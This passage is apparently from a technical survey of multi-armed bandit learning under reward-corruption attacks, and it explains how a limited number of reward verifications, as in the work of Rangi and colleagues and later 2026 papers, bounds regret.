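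Their simplest algorithm checks every reward while it explores, until it has identified the best arm with an error probability of 1/T. It then pulls that arm for the rest of the run and ignores the rewards, so the attacker can no longer influence it. The expected regret is of order Σ (log T)/Δ_i, as with UCB on unmanipulated rewards, and the expected number of checks is of order Σ (log T)/Δ_i². In the running example, a learner that knew the gap could check about 2,900 rewards from each arm to reduce the error probability to one in a million. These 5,800 checks cover 0.6% of the rounds.

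If the arms are hard to tell apart, the algorithm can keep exploring and checking until the end of the run. Rangi and colleagues therefore also built a version of UCB with checks, which has the same guarantees up to constants.

A learner needs at least on the order of log T checks to guarantee logarithmic regret under attack. If it makes at most about (log T)^(1−α) checks for some α > 0, an attacker can push its regret above order log T, though this is a weaker threat than linear regret.

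A fixed limit of B checks protects the learner poorly when the gaps are small. Rangi and colleagues prove that an attacker with an unlimited budget can then force regret of order T·√(K/B) on some problem. With B checks, the learner can reliably detect only gaps larger than about √(K/B), and it may lose that much in every round. For two arms, a million rounds and 10,000 checks, the bound is about 14,000, ignoring constants. This does not conflict with the result that a logarithmic number of checks is enough when the gap is fixed. If each check counts as one unit of regret, the sum of regret and checks on the worst problem is at least of order T^(2/3).

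Rangi and colleagues add a limited number B of reward checks to BARBAR, a defence against corruption. This caps the damage from large corruption at T/√B, up to factors of K and logarithms. They sketch a similar result for attackers when C is known, and leave the case of unknown C open.

Later work gives the adversary more information or reduces the number of audits the learner needs. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) models a group of learners with a shared limit on checks, and an adversary who sees both the arm and whether the learner is checking it. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) considers feedback from several evaluators, some of them unreliable. Its algorithm audits a small share of the feedback to learn whom to trust in which situations, then weights each evaluator accordingly in a linear version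 of UCB. The regret proof counts every round with a wrong trust estimate as corrupted, so a learner with audits still needs a bandit algorithm that tolerates some false rewards.
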